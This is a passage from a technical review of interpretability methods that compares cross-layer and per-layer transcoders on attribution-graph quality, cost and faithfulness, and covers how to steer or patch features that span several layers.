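where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ its decoder vector at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ the encoder vector of $t$. The matrix $J_{\ell \to t}$ describes how the residual stream and the fixed attention carry a direction from layer $\ell$ at the token of $s$ to the place where $t$ reads.

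Suppose $s$ reads at layer 3, $t$ reads at layer 6 on the same token, and $J$ is the identity because attention and normalisation change nothing. If $a_s$ is 2 and the dot products of $e_t$ with the decoder vectors at layers 3, 4 and 5 are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the edge is $2 \times (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 1.6$. All the edges into $t$ add up to its encoder value. The formula also works for PLTs, where the sum has only one term. Other latents, each with its own node and edges, would then supply what the MLPs at layers 4 and 5 add.

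Even with about a hundred active latents per token, a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This usually removes about 90% of the nodes but loses only about 20% of the explained behaviour. For one prompt about an acronym, 55 nodes remained.

A single graph built from the fixed dot products would cover all prompts and so be more useful, but many of the largest dot products connect latents that never fire together. Many of the strongest connections of a latent for naming a game led to unrelated latents. Ameisen and colleagues got more sensible results when they multiplied each dot product by $\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]/\mathbb{E}[a_t]$, the average activation of $s$ weighted by that of $t$. This correction depends on the sample of text, so it loses part of the advantage that Dunefsky and colleagues saw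 in transcoders. It also handles inhibition poorly, because a latent that reliably suppresses another never fires together with it.

### Shorter paths through the graph

Ameisen and colleagues compared attribution graphs from a CLT and from a set of PLTs for the 18-layer model, each with 10 million latents in total. Their measures start from a matrix $N$ that contains the absolute edge weights, scaled so that the edges into each node sum to 1. The power $N^n$ then gives the influence along paths of $n$ edges, and the influence along all paths is

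$$N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I.$$

Path length is the average number of edges from the token embeddings to the output, weighted by influence. Completeness is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from latents and embeddings instead of error nodes. The replacement score, a stricter measure, is the share of influence on the output that traces all the way back to the embeddings instead of to error nodes.

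Averaged over a set of test prompts, the CLT's graphs had shorter paths than the PLTs' graphs, and switching from PLTs to a CLT improved the scores more than any other change of method. The table gives the path lengths for an analogy about capital cities and the two scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via".

| Measure | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length (capitals prompt) | 2.3 | 3.7 |
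| Completeness (interviews prompt) | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score (interviews prompt) | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Longer paths lower the replacement score even when the latents account for each step equally well. If errors supply 20% of every node's input, each step back through the graph keeps 80% of the influence, so a path of two edges keeps 64% and a path of four keeps 41%. On the interviews prompt, the two graphs were almost equally complete but had very different replacement scores. Shorter paths in the CLT graph would produce this difference.

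Much of the difference in path length comes from amplification. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph contains a path of length 7 in which every latent represents Copenhagen and activates the next. The CLT graph replaces these with latents that read at layer 1 and write directly to the later layers. A researcher using PLTs would have to notice that all seven nodes mean much the same thing and group them by hand. Separate SAEs have the same matching problem. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) gives the same reason for using CLTs, that transcoders limited to one layer tend to rediscover a feature at each layer.

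Long chains are also more likely to have a gap. If each PLT independently has a 90% chance of containing the required latent, a chain of seven is complete only 48% of the time. A gap anywhere prevents the researcher from tracing the output back to the prompt.

The shorter path is a better explanation only if the intermediate steps in the original network just pass Copenhagen along. The CLT can also skip steps that do more than that.

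### The cost of writing to many layers

The number of decoder weights in a CLT grows with the square of the number of layers, as in a weakly causal crosscoder. With $L$ layers, a latent has $(L+1)/2$ decoder vectors on average. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and a residual stream of width 2,304, so with 16,384 latents per layer, each encoder or decoder matrix has $16{,}384 \times 2{,}304 = 37.7$ million weights. PLTs for a network of this size have 26 encoder and 26 decoder matrices, while a CLT has 26 encoder and $26 \times 27/2 = 351$ decoder matrices. The table omits biases and also includes a crosscoder and a single dictionary with 16,384 latents in total.

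| Design | Latents in total | Encoder weights | Decoder weights | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLTs | 425,984 | 0.98 billion | 0.98 billion | 1.96 billion |
| CLT | 425,984 | 0.98 billion | 13.25 billion | 14.2 billion |
| Crosscoder | 16,384 | 0.98 billion | 0.98 billion | 1.96 billion |
| Single dictionary | 16,384 | 0.04 billion | 0.04 billion | 0.08 billion |

The CLT is 7.25 times as large as the PLTs and several times as large as the model it explains. The crosscoder is as large as the PLTs but has only 1/26 as many latents. The single dictionary is by far the smallest because all layers use the same vectors. These totals don't show which design is best, because the crosscoder and the single dictionary reconstruct the residual stream rather than predict the MLPs' outputs.

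The comparison at 10 million latents favours the CLT for the same reason. The 18-layer model has no MLP in its first layer, so its CLT covers 17 layers and has an average of nine decoder vectors per latent. With its encoder vector, a CLT latent has ten vectors on average, compared with two for a PLT latent, so the CLT has five times as many weights.

Ameisen and colleagues found that, with equal training compute, CLTs did better than PLTs on some measures and about as well on others. A CLT needs far fewer latents for the same performance, which makes up for the extra compute each one takes. They used ordinary software that multiplies by every weight. If 100 latents are active on a token in the 26-layer example, a decoder that skips inactive latents uses only about 3 million of its 13.25 billion weights, so software that does this should help the CLT more than the PLTs.

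Memory is harder to save, because the weights have to be stored even when a token doesn't use them. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, trained a CLT with 65,536 latents per layer on Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers and a stream of width 2,048. The CLT has about 20 billion weights, compared with just over one billion in the model itself. They split the latents across eight H100 GPUs and trained on 300 million tokens in 17 hours. They also compressed the stored activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4.

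### One linear map for all latents

A CLT learns each latent's later decoder vectors independently, which may be wasteful. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that linear maps between layers, shared by all latents, could capture most of the benefit. If a latent has decoder vector $d$ at its reading layer $k$, its vector at layer $\ell$ would be $T_{k \to \ell}\,d$, with the same matrix $T_{k \to \ell}$ for every latent that reads at layer $k$. In the 26-layer example, a separate map for each of the 325 pairs of layers would add 1.73 billion weights to the PLTs, for a total of 3.7 billion. Using only maps between adjacent layers, applied in sequence, would add 0.13 billion.

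Gangloff's results offer some support, since one near-rotation predicted fairly well where many concept vectors pointed four layers later. But those vectors describe the whole stream, while $T$ would have to predict what each MLP adds to it. A common map also limits how much latents can differ. Each reading layer has 16,384 latents but only 2,304 dimensions, so the map can't independently set whether each latent fades after three layers or continues to the end.

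The closest tests come from a joint replication that Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce. Researchers at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind trained several less compute-intensive designs on GPT-2.

A skip PLT adds a linear map $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ to the output of each transcoder. When a latent in an earlier layer writes $d$ into the residual stream, a later layer's map adds $W_{\text{skip}}\,d$ to that layer's output, which acts like an extra decoder vector for the latent. Skip PLTs had lower reconstruction error than ordinary PLTs, but their replacement scores on GPT-2 were no better. The researchers suspect that the map also passes on errors from earlier layers. On a small Llama model, skip connections seemed to help somewhat, though less than a CLT did. These results count against the simplest version of the idea that skip maps can replace a CLT's extra decoder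 vectors. However, a skip map also has to imitate the linear part of its own MLP, so training doesn't optimize it solely as a map between layers.

Another design gave each latent the same decoder direction at every layer it writes to. It worked well only after the researchers added a learned scale and offset for each layer, and even then it did no better than the other weight-sharing design they tried. This comes close to directly testing whether MLPs write a feature along the same direction at every layer, and the result agrees with Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues' finding that MLPs often write a feature along a new direction.

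The other weight-sharing design, the incremental CLT, gives each latent an encoder and a decoder at every layer and, at each layer, sums the outputs of the latent's encoders up to that point. It performed about as well as PLTs with the same number of weights, and with skip connections added, it matched CLTs of the same size. The researchers were still investigating why, but given this result, a common linear map looks more promising when combined with another way of sharing latents than on its own.

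### Comparisons on other models

The joint replication also compared standard CLTs and PLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. CLTs generally had higher replacement scores at the same sparsity, even when both had the same number of weights, but Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's collaborators describe the PLTs as "not dramatically worse". Extra weights therefore don't fully explain the CLTs' advantage, though that advantage may be smaller than the gap between the scores of 0.61 and 0.37 on one prompt. The replication isn't fully independent, since some of its researchers had worked on the original CLTs.

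McDougall and colleagues compared attribution graphs for Gemma 3 1B on a single prompt, "The National Data Authority (N". The CLT graph needed fewer latents than the PLT graph to account for any given share of the influence on the output. Skip connections reduced the number for both designs, in contrast to the results on GPT-2. Gemma Scope 2 includes PLTs for every layer of all five Gemma 3 models, but CLTs only for the two smallest.

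The largest advantage for CLTs comes from a protein model. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (Tsui, Talreja and colleagues, 2026) presents ProtoMech, which applies CLTs to ESM2-8M, a small model of protein sequences with six layers. The researchers replaced the MLPs with a CLT or with PLTs, kept the original model's attention outputs, and tested how well the final MLP's predicted output could still be used for two tasks: classifying proteins into families, scored by F1, and predicting how mutations affect a protein's function, scored by rank correlation with laboratory measurements.

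| Task | Original model | CLT | PLTs | CLT, selected latents | PLTs, selected latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein families (F1) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Effects of mutations (correlation) | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

For each task, Tsui and colleagues selected a small subset of latents by their effect on the result. The CLT's subsets contained about 150 latents for protein families and 167 for mutations, less than 1% of the dictionary. The researchers also used such subsets to design new protein variants, and a separate neural network rated the CLT's variants above those of the PLTs in 71% of comparisons.

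The test gives the CLT two advantages. Both designs keep the same number of active latents at each layer, but latents from all six layers contribute to the CLT's final output, and only those from the last layer contribute to the PLT's. The CLT can therefore use six times as many active latents for that output. It also has 2.25 times as many weights. Scores also vary widely between protein families, with a standard deviation of 0.34 for the PLTs. On mutations, where the CLT had the same advantages, it was ahead by only 0.03.

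Image models show even less difference. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) compares the designs on ViT-B/32, a model that treats patches of an image as tokens. CLTs matched or slightly beat PLTs when the transcoders replaced MLP outputs only at the token that summarises the image, and the two behaved similarly when they replaced the outputs at all tokens. Both stayed close to the original when they covered only late layers and got worse when they covered all layers. The researchers still chose CLTs for the rest of the work, because the separate decoder vectors show how much each layer contributes to later ones.

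Researchers use both cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and per-layer transcoders (PLTs). Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced open CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and BluelightAI released CLTs with 20,480 latents per layer for two small Qwen3 models. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) uses such CLTs to retest whether language models plan rhymes ahead. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) studies planning with PLTs instead.

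### Neurons as a baseline

Transcoders of either kind are worth using only if they improve on the MLP's own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues found that both CLTs and PLTs did much better than neurons with weak activations set to zero. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) also kept only the most active neurons in each MLP, but passed the output through a trained linear map. The resulting replacement models matched the original model's predictions more closely than those built from transcoders, although they reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately.

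The comparison favours the neurons in one respect, because the linear map was trained partly on the model's predictions. The joint replication shows that such training can bring a replacement model's predictions closer to the original's while its graph explains slightly less. Fine-tuning a skip PLT on GPT-2's predictions reduced its divergence from the original (from 0.33 to 0.20) but also lowered its replacement score (from 0.723 to 0.705).

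Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder latents are close copies of single neurons, with similar encoder and decoder directions. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, these copies accounted for 58 to 83% of all latent activations but a much smaller share of the dictionary. They also reappeared most reliably when training started from a different random seed. The remaining latents covered specific concepts that neurons did not capture, such as particular two-word phrases, but varied more between runs.

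A neuron belongs to one layer, so a PLT latent that copies a neuron can be checked against it directly. A CLT latent that combines the outputs of several MLPs has no single neuron to match. When several neurons in successive layers amplify the same feature, the PLTs may match the network's actual parts more closely, while the CLT gives a shorter description.

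## How cross-layer transcoders can hide intermediate steps

When one CLT latent replaces several MLPs, it leaves out a step if a later MLP used an earlier MLP's result to compute something new. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) argues that the usual training objective encourages this omission.

### Working in parallel or in sequence

Let $M_1$ and $M_2$ again be two consecutive MLPs, with attention left out. In cross-layer superposition, $M_2$'s output would be nearly the same if it received $h$ instead of $h + M_1(h)$, whereas in a multi-step circuit its output depends on $M_1(h)$.

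A researcher can test this by cutting the link between the two layers. $M_2$ then receives $h$, while $M_1$'s output stays in the stream for all later layers:

$$h + M_1(h) + M_2(h).$$

If the feature survives, the layers worked in parallel, and if it disappears, $M_2$ depended on $M_1$. Deleting one layer's neurons is less informative because it also weakens a feature that the layers built jointly.

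Lange and colleagues also suggest a quicker check. They take it as unambiguous evidence of two steps if $M_1$ and $M_2$ write along largely perpendicular directions. That seems too strong, because the crosscoder experiments suggested that MLPs often relay a feature along a new direction without changing its meaning. A relayed feature would look like two steps on this check. It would also fail the cut-link test, since the second MLP has to read the feature to relay it. Both tests can show that $M_2$ used $M_1$'s output. To find out whether $M_2$ computed a different feature, a researcher still needs inputs where one feature should be active without the other, such as text about Paris that doesn't mention the Eiffel Tower.

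### A network with a known answer

To have a case where the true steps are certain, Lange and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand. It has two MLP layers with a residual stream, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) for inputs of 1 or −1. XOR is true when its two inputs differ. Layer 0 has four neurons:

$$\begin{aligned} e &= \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), & f &= \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\\ g &= \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), & h &= \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1). \end{aligned}$$

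Layer 1 has one neuron, $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$. Each of the nine values has its own dimension in the stream.

For the input $(a,b,c,d) = (1,-1,-1,1)$, both XORs are true. Layer 0 gives $e = 1$ and $h = 1$, with $f$ and $g$ at 0, and layer 1 gives $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(2-1) = 1$. If $c$ were 1, only $e$ would be active and $i$ would be 0. Without the link between the layers, layer 1 would output $\mathrm{ReLU}(0-1) = 0$ on every input, so the network needs both steps to compute the answer.

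A CLT can reproduce both layers without the second step. A latent at layer 0 can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3)$, which is 1 on the input above and 0 on the other 15 inputs, where $a-b-c+d$ is at most 2. This latent can write $e$ and $h$ to layer 0's output and $i$ to layer 1's. Twelve latents of this kind, one for each input with at least one true XOR, form a lookup table that reproduces both MLPs exactly, with no latents at layer 1.

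Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 inputs, and it learned a similar solution. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it used only eight latents, all at layer 0. Four correspond to the four inputs with two true XORs. The other four each detect a false XOR and cancel the outputs that should be absent. Reconstruction was perfect, but an attribution graph would show the inputs producing $i$ directly, with no contribution from $e$, $f$, $g$ or $h$.

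PLTs also reconstructed the network perfectly and kept the second step. Their layer 1 encoder read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and fired only when both XORs were true. A PLT latent at layer 0 can't write to layer 1's output, so a layer 1 latent has to produce $i$.

Some readers questioned whether the error matters if the outputs are right. One pointed out that a single-layer network could compute the same function. Lange replied that a CLT is meant to show how the original model solved the task. Another reader cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions on unusual inputs, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. The twelve-latent lookup table does fail on such inputs. For $(1.5, -1.5, 1, 1)$, the original network has $e = 2$ and $i = 1$, while the table gives $e = 2$ and $i = 0$. PLT latents that copy the five neurons would give the right answer.

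Lange considers faithfulness a stronger requirement than correct outputs on new inputs, since two methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every pair of numbers but take different steps. But even by the reader's practical standard, the lookup table can mislead on ordinary inputs. It has no latents that read at layer 1, so it predicts that cutting the link will change nothing, when the network actually stops working.

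### Why training favours the shortcut

The lookup-table shortcut is also sparser than the network's own neurons. If all 16 inputs are equally common, the neurons have an average L0 of 1 at layer 0 and 0.25 at layer 1, for a total of 1.25. The lookup table has one active latent on 12 of the inputs and none on the other four, for an average of 0.75. It therefore does well on both the reconstruction and sparsity terms of the loss, even though it misrepresents how the network computes its output.

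Extra decoder vectors are a bigger drawback in larger networks. Suppose a latent with activation 1 writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers. Concatenated into one vector, they have length $\sqrt{9} = 3$. The table compares this latent with nine separate latents that each write to one layer. The tanh rows use $c = 1$.

| Measure of cost | One latent, nine layers | Nine latents, one layer each |
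|---|---|---|
| Joined length | 3 | 9 |
| Summed lengths | 9 | 9 |
| tanh of joined length | 0.995 | 6.85 |
| tanh of summed lengths | 1.000 | 6.85 |
| Active latents (TopK) | 1 | 9 |

Under TopK, the extra decoder vectors don't count toward the sparsity limit. Under the joined length, the ninth vector adds only $3 - \sqrt{8} = 0.17$ to the penalty, whereas a new latent adds 1. The tanh makes the difference much larger because it levels off at 1, so once a latent is strongly active, longer decoder vectors add almost nothing. Some latents have to be active at layer 0 anyway to predict that layer's output, and having them write more to later layers is penalized less than activating other latents.

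Lange and colleagues consider summed lengths the most promising fix to try first, because one latent would then receive the same penalty as nine. The table shows that this holds only without the tanh. If the sum goes inside the tanh, the single latent's penalty rises from 0.995 to 1.000. With a smaller constant, such as $c = 0.1$, it rises from 0.29 to 0.72, still below the 0.90 for nine latents. Applying the tanh to each layer's length separately and then adding the results would make the two penalties equal.

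This may explain why using summed lengths hardly changed how L0 varied between layers when Hansen tried it on Qwen 3. It did widen the range of decoder lengths, and so of activations, which made $c$ harder to set. Hansen suggested adding a term that penalises decoder lengths directly.

Table size and attention both limit how far a CLT can take the shortcut. With $n$ XORs joined by AND, $2^n$ inputs make every XOR true, so the lookup table needs $2^n$ entries, while the two-step network needs only $2n + 1$ neurons. For ten XORs, that is 1,024 entries compared with 21 neurons. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that such tables may be infeasible in realistic settings, but they didn't study attention. A CLT latent reads at one token position, so it can't skip a step that depends on information attention brings in later.

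### Activity in the early layers

The true steps in a language model's computation are unknown, so Lange and colleagues tested two indirect predictions. If CLTs replace late steps with shortcuts, more latents should be active at early layers, and more of the influence on the output should come from those layers.

The test of the first prediction used a CLT and a set of PLTs trained on GPT-2 small with 100 million tokens, 10,000 latents per layer and an average L0 of about 12 to 15 per layer. The PLTs were trained jointly, with one summed loss, to keep the comparison fair. In the CLT, L0 at layer 0 was often more than three times that of later layers, while in the PLTs it was similar at all layers.

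For the second, they used two public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and added up the positive edges into the most likely output token, layer by layer. With the PLTs, the running total grew roughly linearly with depth. With the CLT, nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1. The number of prompts is uncertain because the method description gives 60 and the plot caption gives 45. The two dictionaries also came from different teams, so differences in training could explain some of the gap.

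Both results fit the theory, but a perfectly faithful CLT could produce them too. Suppose 30 features are present at layer 0 and every later MLP amplifies them. PLTs need 30 active latents at each layer to describe this, while a CLT needs 30 at layer 0 and none afterwards. The CLT's graph would attribute all the later amplification to layer 0. The measurements show that CLTs move activity to early layers, as their designers intended, but can't show how much of that activity was amplification and how much was separate steps.

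Not every CLT has this pattern. In the joint replication that Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce, the number of active latents generally rose with depth and fell sharply only in the last few layers. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports another CLT for GPT-2 small. The model's task is to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, and earlier researchers had worked out part of the mechanism. The most influential latents were often in later layers, and the strongest one for the answer "18" reads at layer 8.

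Those latents still differ from the known mechanism. Earlier work had found neurons that suppress years before the start year and promote years after it. The layer 8 latent promotes large numbers almost regardless of the start year, so it would promote 62 even when the start year is 90. Another is active only for start years from about 6 to 14, and promotes endings between 10 and 30. Goodfire chose the latents from a single prompt, which may have favoured such narrow ones. So a CLT can place its latents at plausible depths and still divide up the computation differently from the network.

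Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for signs of unfaithfulness in the weights of two public CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each latent they calculated the share of its squared decoder length that goes to later layers:

$$\frac{\sum_{\ell > k} \lVert d^{\,\ell} \rVert^2}{\sum_{\ell \ge k} \lVert d^{\,\ell} \rVert^2},$$

where $k$ is the layer at which the latent reads. A latent with equally long vectors at its own layer and four later ones has a share of 0.8. The higher the share, the less the latent's encoder resembled that of any single neuron at layer $k$, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. Most latents that matched no neuron had shares above 0.8.

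They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. This evidence is ambiguous for the same reason as the L0 results. If several MLPs really build a feature together, its latent need not match any one neuron at the layer it reads from, and it should write to later layers.

### Two accounts of the MIT License

A case study of memorised text shows most clearly how the choice of design affects a researcher's conclusions. Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" from the MIT License, a standard software licence. Lange and colleagues compared the two designs' explanations of this prediction.

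In the PLT graph, two groups of late latents together make "sell" almost certain. One promotes forms of "sell", including "sold" and "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes present-tense verbs. The first group gets input from latents for "and/or" and for software licences, and some directly from tokens specific to this text. On this account, the model uses its general knowledge of grammar and adds a small memorised correction.

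The CLT graph also has a latent that promotes forms of "sell" and one that responds to the commas in this list. These two latents connect mainly to latents at layers 0 and 1 that identify single tokens or fire on almost everything. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the present-tense group in this graph, which suggests that the model retrieves the whole phrase from memory.

The present-tense latents seem to reflect something general. They fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 controls. Steering against them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect in a licence the researchers invented. If the latents were specific to the memorised text, the CLT could reasonably have merged them into a latent for the MIT License. Since they also work on other text, the CLT has probably left out a step that the model uses.

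The evidence is not conclusive. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the model may reproduce the licence from a lookup table, in which case the intermediate step is an artifact of the PLTs. The steering result shows that the direction can change the verb's form, but not that the model normally uses it to compute "sell".

One reader suggested that this CLT had simply missed a middle-layer feature. Lange replied that the sparsity penalty makes such misses systematic, and that more case studies were under way. Lange also mentioned an unexplained finding that CLTs fail on memorised sequences, which should be the easiest text for a lookup table. If CLTs do fail on such sequences, the CLT's account of the MIT License is hard to trust, and the license is also an unusual text for judging CLTs in general.

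### Transcoders limited to one layer

Comparing CLTs with PLTs would settle more if PLTs were reliably faithful. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows that they can fail as well, with a network that only computes absolute values. For each coordinate,

$$y_j = |x_j| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_j) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_j),$$

so two neurons per coordinate are the exact mechanism. The inputs are sparse, with most coordinates at 0 and the rest spread evenly between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such inputs finds the right solution easily.

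Olah then made one input, $p = (1,1,1,0,0,\ldots)$, appear repeatedly. When $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra latent that fires on $p$ and writes $p$. This replaces three active latents with one, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The latents for the first three coordinates rotated so that they no longer fired on $p$. The original network treats $p$ like any other input, so only the transcoder memorised it. How strongly it did so depended on the product of the repetition rate and the strength of the sparsity penalty.

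The error shows up when the input changes slightly. Let the extra latent be $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$, which equals 1 on $p$. If $x_1$ falls to 0.9, the true output is $(0.9, 1, 1)$, but the latent also falls to 0.9 and the transcoder returns $(0.9, 0.9, 0.9)$. At $p$, the network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of outputs with respect to inputs, has an identity block where the transcoder's has a block filled with ones.

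Language models also repeat a lot of text, such as licences, so either kind of transcoder might itself memorise the MIT License. Olah argues that a one-layer transcoder can't differ too much from the network's own computation, because it has to match the network's state after each step. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after every operation would probably be the same program. This constraint is weaker for a CLT, as the XOR network shows. The CLT matched the outputs of both layers, but a latent at layer 0 had already determined layer 1's output.

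Tests on larger models suggest that PLTs are far from an ideal reference. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's. Latents that copy single neurons accounted for nearly all of that similarity, and the remaining latents alone reached about 0.05. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), where the true features are known, a transcoder had a reconstruction error of just 0.01, but its output directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for an SAE.

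### Proposed remedies

Lange and colleagues list several remedies besides summed lengths, none of which they had systematically tested. Penalizing uneven L0 across layers would discourage active latents from concentrating in early layers, but it could force latents into layers that do little. Rewarding latents that track the activity of real neurons would tie the dictionary more closely to the network, but it might defeat the purpose of using a dictionary instead of the neurons.

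Limiting how far a latent can write would make a CLT smaller and less likely to hide intermediate steps. In an 80-layer model, a full CLT has 3,240 decoder matrices, while one whose latents write to at most five layers has 390. The five-layer limit would prevent a latent at layer 0 from directly producing the output at layer 60. It wouldn't have helped with the XOR network, where the skipped step was in the next layer, and latents could still take a series of five-layer shortcuts. In the closest available test, windowed crosscoders did no better than smaller full ones that used the same compute, which suggests that limiting the range may not make CLTs more efficient. The joint replication lists the effect of a limited range on CLTs as an open question.

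Olah proposes training on the Jacobian directly, by adding the penalty

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2,$$

the sum of the squared differences between the two matrices. Computing it in full would be very expensive, but multiplying both matrices by random vectors and comparing the results gives a cheap estimate. In the absolute-value problem, this removed the memorising latent, although the latents for the three coordinates stayed slightly rotated.

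A transcoder can artificially improve its match to the Jacobian somewhat by adding latents with large weights and very negative biases, which have steep derivatives but are barely active. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also take part in other features, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large component for the active feature and nine small ones that are side effects of superposition. A faithful description should leave out the small components, so some of the mismatch behind the 0.3 in Gemma may be harmless.

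Lindsey, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, change the architecture instead. Each unit of their replacement layer applies a linear map to the input when active, whereas a transcoder latent can only add a fixed vector. With 50 active latents, a transcoder's Jacobian has rank 50 at most, however complex the MLP, but the Jacobian of a mixture with 50 active units can have a much higher rank. On the 18-layer model, the mixtures matched the MLP's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders did at the same L0. Larger transcoders seemed to match it less well than smaller ones, so bigger dictionaries alone may not make transcoders more faithful.

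Both proposals treat one layer at a time. For a CLT, the comparison would have to hold the earlier latents fixed and measure how each layer's predicted output responds to that layer's own input. In the XOR network, this response is zero at layer 1 because no latent reads that layer's input, while the real neuron responds to all four of its inputs whenever it is active. Penalizing that difference would therefore push the CLT to restore the missing step, which would require an extra active latent.

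## Steering and testing features that span layers

Researchers can test whether a dictionary describes the steps a network takes by switching a latent off or turning it up, then checking whether the rest of the network changes as the dictionary predicts. The same operation, called steering, can change a model's behaviour. When a feature spans several layers, researchers also have to decide what to change at each one.

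### Switching a feature on or off

With one direction at one layer, the operation is simple. For a latent with activation $a$ and decoder vector $d$, Laptev and colleagues rescale the feature by a factor $r$:

$$h \leftarrow h + (r-1)\,a\,d.$$

Setting $r$ to 0 removes the feature, 2 doubles it and −1 reverses it. Adding $s\,d$, with a chosen strength $s$, introduces a feature that isn't active.

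If all layers share a dictionary, a feature has the same direction $d$ at every layer, and the researcher only has to choose the layers at which to intervene. Intervening at one layer may not be enough, because a later MLP can write the feature again. Matched latents from separate dictionaries have their own direction and activation at each layer, so the intervention can follow a feature whose direction changes between layers. But if the latents are matched wrongly, the intervention will steer something else.

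A crosscoder or CLT latent has a single activation, so switching it off implies a change at every layer it writes to. The change is to the residual stream for a crosscoder and to the MLP outputs for a CLT. A crosscoder latent's activation is a poor check on whether the feature is gone from every layer, because Demou and colleagues found that the activation effectively depends on only one or two layers.

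### Counting an effect twice

Ameisen and colleagues warn that adding a latent's decoder vector at each layer as the model runs can count the latent's effect twice, because later layers also respond to the first change.

Suppose the MLP at layer 1 writes a feature with strength 1, and each of the next three MLPs adds half of the feature's current strength in the residual stream. Ignoring normalisation, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can describe this with one latent that has an activation of 1 and decoder vectors of length 1, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.125 at layers 1 to 4. To double the feature, a researcher adds each decoder vector again at its layer.

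| Layer | Strength the MLP writes | Total in the stream | Increase with vectors added at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1.125 | 3.375 | 6.75 |

Doubling the feature should increase its total strength at layer 4 by 3.375, but it increases it by 6.75. At layer 2, for example, the MLP responds to the extra 1 by writing an extra 0.5, and the researcher then adds another 0.5 for the same effect. Subtracting the vectors to switch the feature off would leave a strength of −3.375 instead of 0, provided the MLPs respond to negative strengths in the same way.

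The error depends on how the network computes the feature. If the four MLPs worked in parallel, each computing its part from the original input, the change would affect none of them, and adding every vector would give exactly 3.375. The correct procedure therefore depends on whether the feature is in cross-layer superposition or is computed by a multi-step circuit.

A crosscoder makes the problem worse because its decoder lengths would be the totals in the third column, which already include what earlier layers wrote. Adding all four would increase the strength by 8.125 even if no MLP responded. Intervening at one layer and letting the stream carry the change forward is safer.

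### Constrained and iterative patching

To avoid double counting, Ameisen and colleagues use constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, take the MLP outputs from an ordinary run, and change the latent's contribution to each output in the range. They then hold these outputs fixed so that no MLP in the range can respond to the change. After the range, the model runs normally. Attention patterns stay as they were in the ordinary run. In the example above, removing the latent over all four layers leaves a strength of exactly 0.

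However, the experiment can't show how layers inside the range would have reacted. If the range covered the whole model, every MLP output would be fixed in advance, so the experiment wouldn't test how the MLPs respond. For example, the 18-layer model completes the acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG". Latents for "Analytics" act mostly through other latents, at layer 13 and beyond, that promote parts of the acronym. A range that includes those layers blocks this route, so the measured effect should shrink even though the "Analytics" latents matter just as much.

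Iterative patching instead recomputes the latents inside the range after each change. This captures the reactions, at least as the CLT represents them, but repeated encoding and decoding lets errors build up. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking attribution graphs because it makes a more precise change.

Even then, part of the check is nearly certain to succeed. Suppose a graph shows that latent A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes some word. The edge from A to B is a fixed linear effect of A's decoder vectors on B's encoder value. Removing A will therefore almost certainly lower B, and is guaranteed to if the range ends at the layer where B reads. The informative part is whether C and the word also change.

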